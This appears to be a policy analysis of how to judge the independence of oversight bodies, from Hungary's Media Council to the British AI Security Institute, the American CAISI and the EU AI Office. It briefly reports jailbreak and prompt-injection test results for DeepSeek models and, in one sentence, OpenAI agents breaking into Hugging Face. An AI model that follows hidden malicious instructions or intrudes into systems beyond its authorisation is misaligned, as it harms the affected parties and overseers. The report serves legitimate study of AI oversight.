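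For a firm with an even chance of facing enforcement, a typical shift towards the party in control cut that chance by about 19 or 23 per cent, depending on the statistical model. Monetary penalties fell by only about 3 per cent, and that estimate was not always statistically significant. Steel found little evidence of bias at an earlier stage, where career staff can open investigations without political appointees' approval.

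Steel's result for investigations comes from the change from Bush to Obama, and the result for enforcement mainly from the change from Obama to Trump, so the difference between the stages may partly be a difference between administrations. This weakens the apparent case for leaving decisions to career staff. Research that Simon Business School summarises also found some of the strongest partisan influence in SEC investigations. Its explanation is that career staff see what the commissioners want and expect acting on it to help their careers. Staff who anticipate politicians' wishes also lack actual independence, so an assessor should test decisions to open cases as well as the penalties.

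### Tests that need only one case

When oversight bodies are new and breaches are rare, there are too few cases to compare. An assessor can still check whether a trivial fault, already corrected, brought the heaviest sanction. The bar on renewing Klubrádió's licence is an example because, according to Sorbán, it applied even to faults that the authorities had already punished or a station had corrected. But the statute contained that bar, so the assessor should also establish who chose the sanction.

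A regulator that chooses its criteria after it has seen the bids can choose criteria that favour a particular bidder. In 2022 the Media Council held another tender for Klubrádió's old frequency, and Klubrádió lost by one point to Spirit FM. Mérték Media Monitor links Spirit FM's operator to a family that leads a pro-Fidesz congregation. The deciding point came from the Council's subjective view of the programme plans. The call for tenders had said only that the Council could reward any element that the other criteria did not cover, and the Council then gave up to eight points for a low share of daytime repeats.

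Wanting fewer repeats is reasonable, but a bidder who had known about the criterion could have planned for it. Klubrádió argued this in court and lost at first instance. It also complained that the Council had counted the soundtracks of old television programmes, broadcast on Spirit FM, as new material.

A missed deadline is more informative when the regulator normally meets its deadlines. Nagy reports that Media Council tenders often overran the statutory time limit between 2010 and 2015, and that the Council had to repeat the procedure for 60 per cent of the frequencies. A late decision there could be ordinary inefficiency, so the assessor should compare the delay with the usual one and ask who gained from it. After Klubrádió went off the air in 2021, the Council gave Spirit FM a temporary licence for its frequency. Parliament had raised the maximum length of such licences from 30 to 180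 days a few months earlier. By the time of the 2022 tender, Spirit FM's programme had been on the frequency for more than a year, under a succession of companies.

How often courts overturn a regulator depends on the courts as well as the regulator. Hungarian courts upheld the Klubrádió decisions that the Court of Justice later condemned, but they sometimes ruled against the Council, finding for example that it had unlawfully penalised the broadcaster RTL for showing a film from a campaign for sexual tolerance. An assessor should count how many decisions outlets challenged as well as how many challenges they won, since outlets that expect to lose may not sue. A regulator can also lose often because it takes on powerful companies with good lawyers.

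Disobeying a final judgment is harder to excuse, because the law is no longer in doubt. Mérték Media Monitor's *Media Council redraws the radio market* reports that in 2013 the Council had still not signed a contract with Klubrádió that a final ruling required. The assessor should check whom each judgment binds. Mérték Media Monitor and the Rule of Law Lab's *The Repression of Independent Media in Hungary, 2010–2025* (2026) describes judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on press freedom as largely unenforced. Its main examples concern secret surveillance and reporters' access to public institutions, so they are evidence about the Hungarian state more than about the Media Council.

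### Equivalent signs for a testing institute

For an institute that only tests AI models, the method still begins with a complete list of every model above a chosen level of capability, whether or not the institute tested it. The list should come from public release records, not from the institute. Developers sometimes mention a government test in the documents they release with a model, which can reveal tests whose results the institute never published.

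Suppose an institute tested six models from domestic developers and six from foreign ones, and published critical reports on four of the foreign models and none of the domestic ones. If the four reports were spread at random across the twelve models, the probability that all four would be about foreign models is 3 per cent (Fisher's exact test, one-sided). One innocent explanation is that the institute has different access to the two groups. Domestic developers may let it test models before release on condition that it keeps the results private, while anyone can download some foreign models and publish what they find. The assessor could check this by looking at domestic models that are also free to download. If the institute has published nothing critical about those either, and outside researchers have found similar flaws in them, access does not explain the gap.

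| Sign at a licensing body | Equivalent at a testing institute | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| It punishes critical stations and excuses friendly ones for the same breach | It reports a flaw in one developer's model and omits the same flaw in a model from a developer the government favours | It had no access to the second model, or tested it before anyone knew of the flaw |
| A trivial, corrected fault brings the heaviest sanction | It issues a public warning about a minor flaw that the developer has already fixed | Many users still run the old version |
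| It adds a criterion after seeing the bids | It changes a test or a pass mark after seeing the results | The original test turned out to be faulty |
| It misses a deadline and a favoured station benefits | It holds back a report until after a trade deal or a government purchase | The developer needed time to fix a dangerous flaw |
| Courts often overturn its decisions | Outside researchers cannot reproduce its findings | They tested a different version of the model |
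| It ignores court rulings | It leaves known errors uncorrected, or ignores auditors and parliamentary committees | Secrecy law prevents a full reply |

Trade and procurement need particular care because some government influence is legitimate. A government that is about to buy a model has good reason to have its institute test that model first, so its plans will naturally affect what the institute tests, but they should not affect the findings. Steel's approach suggests checking this by following the same developer before and after its relations with the government change. If the institute's reports on a company become harsher soon after the company's public quarrel with a minister, while outside testers see no change in the models, the quarrel is the more likely cause.

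A captured institute can criticise a foreign rival without political risk, so such criticism is poor evidence of independence. A published finding that a system in government use has a serious flaw is much better evidence, and so is an admission that the institute's own earlier test missed something. A young institute may not have had occasion to publish either, so their absence proves little. To check, the assessor can list the AI systems that ministries have bought or promoted, identify those in which outside researchers have reported serious faults, and see whether the institute tested them and what it published.

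## The British and American AI institutes

Neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a founding act that provides for its independence. Each is a unit inside a government department, so both would score 0 under Gilardi's rule for ministries. An assessor has to judge their independence by how governments have treated them.

### A British institute without a founding act

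Britain's AI Safety Institute began with a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced the institute that November at an international summit on AI safety. It replaced the temporary Frontier AI Taskforce, which had started with £100 million of public money. Leading AI companies agreed at the outset to work with the institute, according to the press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

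The British institute's founding document is a command paper (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), which ministers present to Parliament without a vote. The paper gives the director no legally enforceable rights. Ministers could therefore change the institute's name, remit and department without legislation, and they have since changed all three.

The institute's staff are civil servants, so general law gives them some protection that the command paper does not. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires selection on merit through fair and open competition, with some exceptions. But it gives the institute's director no fixed term and leaves the management of the civil service to the prime minister. The government funds the institute from its own budget, and the funding has been generous so far. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute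 tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

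This was government direction, set publicly by a minister who gave reasons and singled out no company or party. But dropping a subject is also an effective way to avoid unwelcome findings, because if nobody does the research, an assessor has no suppressed report to find.

Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now, warned instead that superficial scrutiny in the name of security could clear systems for military use before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted evaluations insulated from partnerships with industry. The department's announcement gave some reason for concern, since it included Anthropic's promise to keep working closely with the institute.

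### The missing statute

Ritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won the election, the government began drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of advanced AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. The campaign group ControlAI says ministers also promised to turn the British AI institute from an advisory body into a statutory one.

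Ministers have since neither confirmed nor withdrawn that promise. In July 2025 the science secretary was asked in a written question whether he planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), the junior minister, replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention the institute.

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the British government declined to back the MP Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill but left room for narrower national security measures. Later that month the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In October, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) promised a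 specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and said the government would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services.

None of this had given the institute new powers by 18 November, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report lists the lack of statutory powers over access to models among ten gaps in British law, and notes that the institute is not a regulator.

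The debate has been almost entirely about the institute's powers. None of the ten gaps the committee identified concerns the institute's independence from ministers. One is a lack of independent verification, meaning verification independent of the companies. The committee also wants the government to decide what risk is acceptable and to answer to Parliament for those decisions. If Parliament adopted every recommendation, the institute could gain the right to demand a model for testing, and a minister could still tell it what to do with the results.

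ControlAI proposes an independent regulator, but would put it under a government department. Its degree of independence would depend on the wording of the act. A clause that merely called the institute independent would add 0.05 to its score on Gilardi's index.

An institute can also do useful work without a statute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. They add that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

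### Closer to the prime minister

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government moved responsibility for the British institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). The institute had been part of the science department, which the government was abolishing, according to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*. At the end of November the institute's website still listed it as part of the science department.

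The new office also houses the AI Taskforce, which Narayan leads and Lord Vallance chairs. The Taskforce's job is to speed up the use of AI in public services and promote growth. If the institute found a serious flaw in a system the Taskforce was promoting, the same office would be responsible for both the warning and the promotion. Putting them together is a legitimate way to organise a government, but it puts the institute closer to the people its findings might embarrass.

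Staff roles overlap too. In 2025 Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to the prime minister and the science secretary (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*). Leung left both posts in September 2026 for personal reasons, but became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

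Maggetti's measure of independence counted contacts and career moves between politicians and regulators, and the British institute would score poorly on both. The same closeness may help a warning reach the prime minister quickly, which is much of what an institute without powers can hope to achieve.

The institute has had at least three directors in about three years:

- Oliver Ilott held the post at the end of the first year, when Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, reviewed its work.
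- Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in early 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *AI Security Institute*.
- Henry de Zoete had taken over by September 2026, and by November shared the title with Nate Burnikell.

That is a turnover rate of about 1, five times the average for West European regulators. This is weak evidence of interference, because one of the three was a stand-in and British civil servants often change jobs.

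De Zoete's career is more informative, because de Zoete had advised two Conservative politicians, Michael Gove and Sunak, yet got the post under a Labour government. This is only one appointment, but loyalty to the governing party cannot explain it.

In a letter to de Zoete, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had left a request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, is a Labour MP, so the complaint did not come from the opposition. The delay overlapped with the move between departments, which may explain it, and the institute gave evidence in October (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

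On 29 November the two directors wrote to Burnham, and the Prime Minister's Office published their letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Prompt publication is a good sign, but the office controlled it, and outsiders cannot tell how many letters it keeps private.

### The American centre and its new mission

The U.S. Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of its agencies. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the institute survived.

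In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center's new mission included testing commercial models by voluntary agreement, assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries, and representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

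The American centre's duty to defend the industry abroad goes further than anything in the British remit. It gives the centre a reason to avoid findings that foreign regulators could use. The duty is public, so it counts as government direction, but it also serves the companies whose models the centre tests.

Congress has done little to establish the centre in law. It set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, much less than the British taskforce's initial £100 million. Two bills that year, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House of Representatives, would have given the institute a statutory basis. Committees approved both, but neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

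No statute sets the term of the American institute's director or limits dismissal. The Biden administration chose the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who had been an economic aide in the White House. Kelly left in February 2025, within weeks of Trump's inauguration. The one change of government in that period was followed by a change of director, so the vulnerability index is 1, the worst possible score.

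The figure is almost meaningless because it rests on a single event, and former presidential aides often leave when the other party wins. The event does show that the post changed hands as a political one would. Even after *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress could probably protect the director from removal as long as the centre only tests and reports.

### Testing Chinese models

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan directed the centre to evaluate advanced Chinese models. That September the centre published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks.

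DeepSeek's models did worse on performance and security:

- Agents built on its most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.
- With a common jailbreaking technique, which is a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards, that model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8 per cent.
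- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance.

One objection is that the White House chose the target and the commerce secretary celebrated the result. The test of political narratives was also one-sided, because it covered the Chinese Communist Party's claims but not the American government's.

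Another objection concerns the choice of American models. *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Cisco researchers tried 50 harmful prompts on several models that January. DeepSeek's R1 failed on all of them and OpenAI's o1-preview on 26 per cent. But Llama 3.1 405B, an American model that Meta had released for anyone to download, failed on 96 per cent, so weak safeguards were evidently not limited to Chinese developers.

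The centre has a good answer to part of this. One of the four American models it tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also free to download, so the centre did not compare DeepSeek only with closed products. Cisco's result also supports the centre's main finding about DeepSeek, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests on the published models.

The centre has also looked for flaws in American systems. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that the centre had found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that performs tasks on a user's behalf, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The public learned of these flaws from the developer after they were fixed, but learned of the Chinese flaws from a government report with a critical title. This is partly because OpenAI had agreed to let the centre test its product, while DeepSeek had no such agreement.

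On this evidence, the government directed what the centre tested, but there is no sign that it changed the findings. However, the centre's criticism of a foreign rival is poor evidence that it is independent.

### The model-access order and the export controls

In spring 2026 the administration moved towards closer oversight of new models. It announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

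In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary process in which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any intention to create a licensing regime.

Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model for general use on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to stop the company offering Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to any foreign national. Anthropic withdrew both models. Four days later, a member of the House of Lords said that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes' notice, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both models returned on 1 July.

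About two weeks after the directive, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos, Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI agreed to the request, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives also said the voluntary framework did not yet exist.

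Anthropic and OpenAI each give selected organisations early access to models with strong hacking abilities, to help them secure their own software. The lists of organisations now need government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relies on CNBC's reporting.

The administration disputes that account, and the order's text supports its position. An official told reporters that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", and that the government was working with all the leading developers to make the technology more secure without stifling innovation (Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*).

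*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. That is the better description, because a company that has seen a competitor lose two products to an export-control directive is not free to refuse a voluntary request from the same government.

The Commerce Department, the centre's parent, issued the directive, and the White House made the request to OpenAI. An assessor who examined only the centre's reports and directors could find nothing wrong and miss the decisions that mattered most to developers.

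### Direction or capture

The case for a political motive rests on an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). About three months before the June directive, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and effectively blacklisted it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

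The courts have split on that dispute. In August a federal court in California held that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, accepting the argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Neither ruling concerned the export controls.

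The evidence against a political motive is also substantial. Officials and banks feared what hackers could do with the models. The White House had been drafting guidance since April to let agencies use new Anthropic models despite the designation, which is hard to reconcile with an intent to ruin the company. The controls ended within three weeks. The White House also restricted a comparable model from OpenAI, which had cooperated with the administration.

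OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic received an order. Timing could explain the difference without favouritism, because Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. Two cases are too few to rule out favouritism, but the similar treatment of OpenAI makes it less likely that the quarrel alone explains the directive.

The new review process covers only "closed" models, which developers keep under their own control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). It therefore applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not to the downloadable models that Meta and Nvidia are developing. The exemption is odd on security grounds, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. However, the best downloadable models have lagged behind the closed ones, so officials may consider reviewing them less urgent. The administration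 met technology leaders in August to settle the process, which gave the companies a say in the rules that the public did not have.

In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of a model's hacking abilities could help attackers. Releasing the names of organisations that applied for early access and did not get it would carry much less risk, and outsiders need those names to run the most useful test for selective treatment.

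| Episode | Most likely reading | Evidence that would point to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's new remit, 2025 | Government direction | An order to stop a study already under way because of its likely findings |
| The British institute's move, 2026 | Government direction | A report withheld or softened because it criticised a system the Taskforce was promoting |
| The DeepSeek evaluation, 2025 | Direction of the subject, not the findings | The centre finding the same flaws in a favoured American model and leaving them out |
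| The export controls on Anthropic, 2026 | Government direction, with a political motive possible but unproven | Officials' messages linking the directive to the Pentagon dispute |
| The closed-model review, 2026 | Unclear | The exemption surviving after a downloadable model becomes equally dangerous |

### Dependence on companies for access

Both institutes test the newest models only when developers agree, a weakness that would remain even without political interference. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the British institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, but by September it had lost that position.

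The Financial Times reported that month that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader raised the report with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Politico then reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan reports that an official said the companies were American and the aim was to secure American systems first.

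Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

Washington reversed the request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between press reports of the request and of its reversal. The institute must have lost access earlier, because Anthropic had already held back its Mythos 5.1 model when Politico published.

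The White House could stop the British institute's most valuable work with a request to two companies, without involving any British minister. This was not capture, since the White House controlled neither the institute's staff nor its findings, but a test of political independence that covers only a body's own government would miss it.

The institute could face the same pressure from a company acting alone. If a developer disliked a published finding, it could delay sharing its next model, and staff who expected this might soften their reports. There is no evidence that this has happened, and it would be hard to detect. The best available check is to compare what the institute publishes about models it tests by agreement with what it publishes about models that anyone can download.

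The American centre is less vulnerable to companies that are reluctant to cooperate, because its government has shown that it can use export controls. This makes the centre's access more secure but also ties it more closely to what the administration wants. The British institute has little coercive power behind it, so it depends more on companies' goodwill.

A British law compelling access would only partly solve the problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer under pressure from Washington might delay its British launch instead.

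Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access and do more to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that test and certify AI systems for others. That would make it less dependent on a few developers, but an institute that helps an industry grow may become reluctant to criticise it. The institute could also do more testing after models are released, when any customer can use them. Developers could not easily prevent this, but any warning about a downloadable model would come too late to stop its spread.

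## AI authorities in the European Union, South Korea and Japan

Unlike Britain and the United States, the European Union, South Korea and Japan have all passed general laws on artificial intelligence. These laws give public bodies tasks, and in Europe the power to impose heavy fines, but they do much less to protect those bodies' leaders from ministers. The strongest protection any AI authority has comes from older European laws on data protection and telecoms.

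### The EU AI Office

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems.

The EU's AI Office is a unit of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places it inside the department for digital policy and subjects it to that department's annual management plan. Its officials come from posts the department already had, and the EU's Digital Europe spending programme pays its operating costs. The decision contains no clauses on the Office's head, terms of office, dismissal or instructions.

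The Office also cannot decide cases. It investigates possible breaches and helps prepare decisions, but the Commission makes them. Its other duties include speeding up the use of AI and contributing to the EU's competitiveness, so, like the British prime minister's office, it both warns about AI and promotes it.

According to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The case for an EU AI Agency*, the two members who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament originally proposed an independent office with its own legal personality, funding and staff.

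The European AI Office's independence depends on who is trying to interfere. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a French or German minister cannot lawfully order the Office to drop an inquiry into a national company. On paper, this is better protection from national governments than most national regulators have. But the Office has no protection from the commissioners themselves, who are politicians and are also responsible for trade policy.

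Member states do have a say through the AI Board, where their representatives discuss how to apply the act. The government holding the EU's rotating presidency chaired the board's November 2026 meeting. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that, under new rules, the board will elect its chair for two years, which loosens the link between the chair and the presidency.

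### Trade threats and the Commission

*The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, examines what happens when the European Commission both enforces digital rules and negotiates trade. The United States has openly asked for concessions on digital rules in return for relief from steel tariffs. The Commission has given way to American pressure before, as when it suspended work on a digital levy in July 2021. The brief also warns that the Commission could make the opposite error and punish foreign firms too readily to help European ones.

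It uses a simple game to explain why an independent enforcer might help. Suppose, with invented figures, that the EU gains 2 from enforcing the rules against an American company and loses 5 in a trade war. If the United States is certain to retaliate, the EU ends up with 2 − 5 = −3 if it enforces the rules and 0 if it does not, so it gives way. But retaliation also hurts the United States, and is worthwhile only if it can change what the EU does. If an agency that the Commission cannot instruct makes the decision, the threat loses its purpose.

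Bruegel's argument is sound but incomplete. An independent enforcer can apply only existing law, and a foreign government could press the EU to change that law. Lawmakers have already amended the AI Act once, in 2026. Independence also does not prevent threats. Bruegel's example is an American threat against Britain in January 2026, after the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X. Bruegel calls the threat empty because the British government does not control Ofcom's investigations.

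Bruegel nevertheless advises against creating an independent agency for the AI Act now, though it recommends one for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It argues that the AI rules are still changing and that the Commission would lose the expertise it needs to revise them. This objection is about timing, and the AI Act requires the Commission to consider in 2029 whether the EU needs an agency.

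The European Securities and Markets Authority is one possible example for an independent EU AI regulator to follow. Its chair serves a five-year term, renewable once, and can be removed only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of office. The authority also collects fees from the firms it supervises, whereas the AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to pay fees.

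### What the AI Office has done so far

The Office has had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The questions covered how many incidents had happened, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

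It is mildly encouraging that the Commission sent these questions to two prominent American companies during a trade dispute. But requesting information is an easy step, and the harder decisions, such as whether to fine a company or order it to withdraw a model, would come later. Civil society groups and researchers have urged EU leaders to take such measures if necessary.

Critics already think enforcement is too weak. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, said it was not at the level he would like. The newsletter also cites a New York Times report that von der Leyen and the other commissioners had not decided whether to strengthen AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical costs. Their indecision would be a sign of political interference only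 if it influenced a particular case.

Inaction can also have innocent explanations. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it was unclear whether the act applied, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Office is small for its job. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* cites a commissioner's reply to Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, just over 40 of them in the AI safety unit.

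Four months of requests are too few to test for selective enforcement, but an assessor can already list every developer the rules cover, including European ones, and record who received which questions and when.

### Which national authorities have states chosen?

Each EU member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems in use, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify certain systems before sale. A state with several market surveillance authorities must choose one as its single point of contact.

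Most states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, counted nine states that had named both kinds of authority by 17 June 2026. Another 12 had named one, or had announced or proposed their choices, and six had named none. In November, governments were still reporting to the AI Board on their appointments.

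Other counts differ because they measure different things. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight contact points on the European Commission's official list in March. An April version of that list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marked three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision and omitted Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which the Future of Life Institute counts as complete.

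Sources conflict on whether Denmark has designated its AI supervisors. Its law naming three market surveillance authorities took effect on the day of the deadline, but the Danish newspaper B.T. reported a year later, in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), that the country had not yet designated national supervision. The report concerned new rules on labelling chatbots and manipulated content, so the gap may have been limited to those rules.

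The table sorts the Future of Life Institute's data by the type of body that serves, or would serve, as the single point of contact.

| Type of body | Named by June 2026 | Proposed or not yet final |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms or communications regulator | Cyprus, Finland, Lithuania, Slovenia | Czech Republic, Germany, Portugal, Romania, Sweden |
| Minister or ministry department | Hungary, Ireland | France |
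| Other government agency | Denmark, Italy, Malta | Latvia, Netherlands, Slovakia |
| New AI body | | Poland, Spain |
| Data protection authority | | Luxembourg |

Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named nobody, though Austria and Belgium were expected to choose their telecoms regulators.

The contact point often shares enforcement with other authorities. In Ireland, a minister coordinates 15 market surveillance authorities, and the country planned a national AI office to take over that role. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) classified 20 of 30 European countries as spreading the task over existing bodies and eight as concentrating it in one. These figures are approximate. The paper counts the Netherlands among the eight, for example, although the Dutch draft law shares the task among ten authorities.

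Spreading the work across 15 bodies makes political control harder in one respect, since a government would have to influence all of them instead of one. But it also leaves each body with fewer cases, so unequal treatment will be harder to detect.

### How much independence the AI Act requires

The AI Act obliges national authorities to act independently and impartially, but it sets no minimum term of office and no limits on dismissal. Ministers serve as market surveillance authorities in Hungary and Ireland, so either the clause mainly requires independence from the firms they supervise, or those two states are breaching it. The Commission's list includes the Irish minister without comment, which fits the first reading but does not settle the question. A group of organisations led by the consumer federation BEUC noticed the weakness early and asked the Commission for independent national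 authorities, according to CAIDP Europe's *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*.

The act is much stricter in one area, high-risk AI systems that police, border or judicial authorities use or that could influence elections. Article 74(8) requires the supervisor of these systems to be a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. Those conditions, set by a 2016 directive on police data, ban outside instructions, require a separate public budget and terms of at least four years for members, and allow members to be dismissed only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the requirements of the post.

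Few authorities outside that area have comparable protection, but Denmark and Malta have each made their data protection authority one of several market surveillance authorities. EU data protection law gives these authorities complete independence in their data protection work, so the ban on instructions may not extend to their other AI tasks. The limits on dismissal should still help, because they protect the officeholder regardless of which decision the government objects to.

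The same distinction applies to telecoms regulators. The EU rule that helped Europa Way in Italy may not cover a regulator's AI work. But EU telecoms law also protects the regulator's head from arbitrary dismissal, and that protection would constrain a minister who wanted to punish an AI decision. A state that gives AI oversight to its telecoms regulator therefore gets some independence without writing new clauses.

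The EU also gives strong protection to one of its own AI authorities, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees AI systems that EU institutions use and can fine those institutions. Only the Court of Justice can dismiss the supervisor, who serves a five-year term. The AI Office, which oversees the most powerful commercial models, has no such protection.

### Italy: two agencies under the prime minister

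Italy's Law 132 of 2025 took effect on 10 October that year. It made the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) the market surveillance authority and contact point, and the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) the notifying authority. The Bank of Italy and two other financial supervisors oversee AI in finance. The law left the powers of the data protection authority and of AGCOM, the communications regulator, unchanged.

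ACN answers to the prime minister. Under the 2021 decree-law that founded it, the prime minister appoints and removes its director general after discussion in cabinet. The director's term lasts at most four years and can be extended by up to four more, but it offers little security because the prime minister can end it early.

In a November 2024 opinion on the draft law, the Commission reminded Italy that authorities supervising AI in policing, migration, justice and democratic processes must be as independent as data protection authorities. It did not object to government agencies supervising AI in other areas. An Italian agency can lawfully oversee a recruitment program, for example, with less independence than it would need to oversee police facial recognition.

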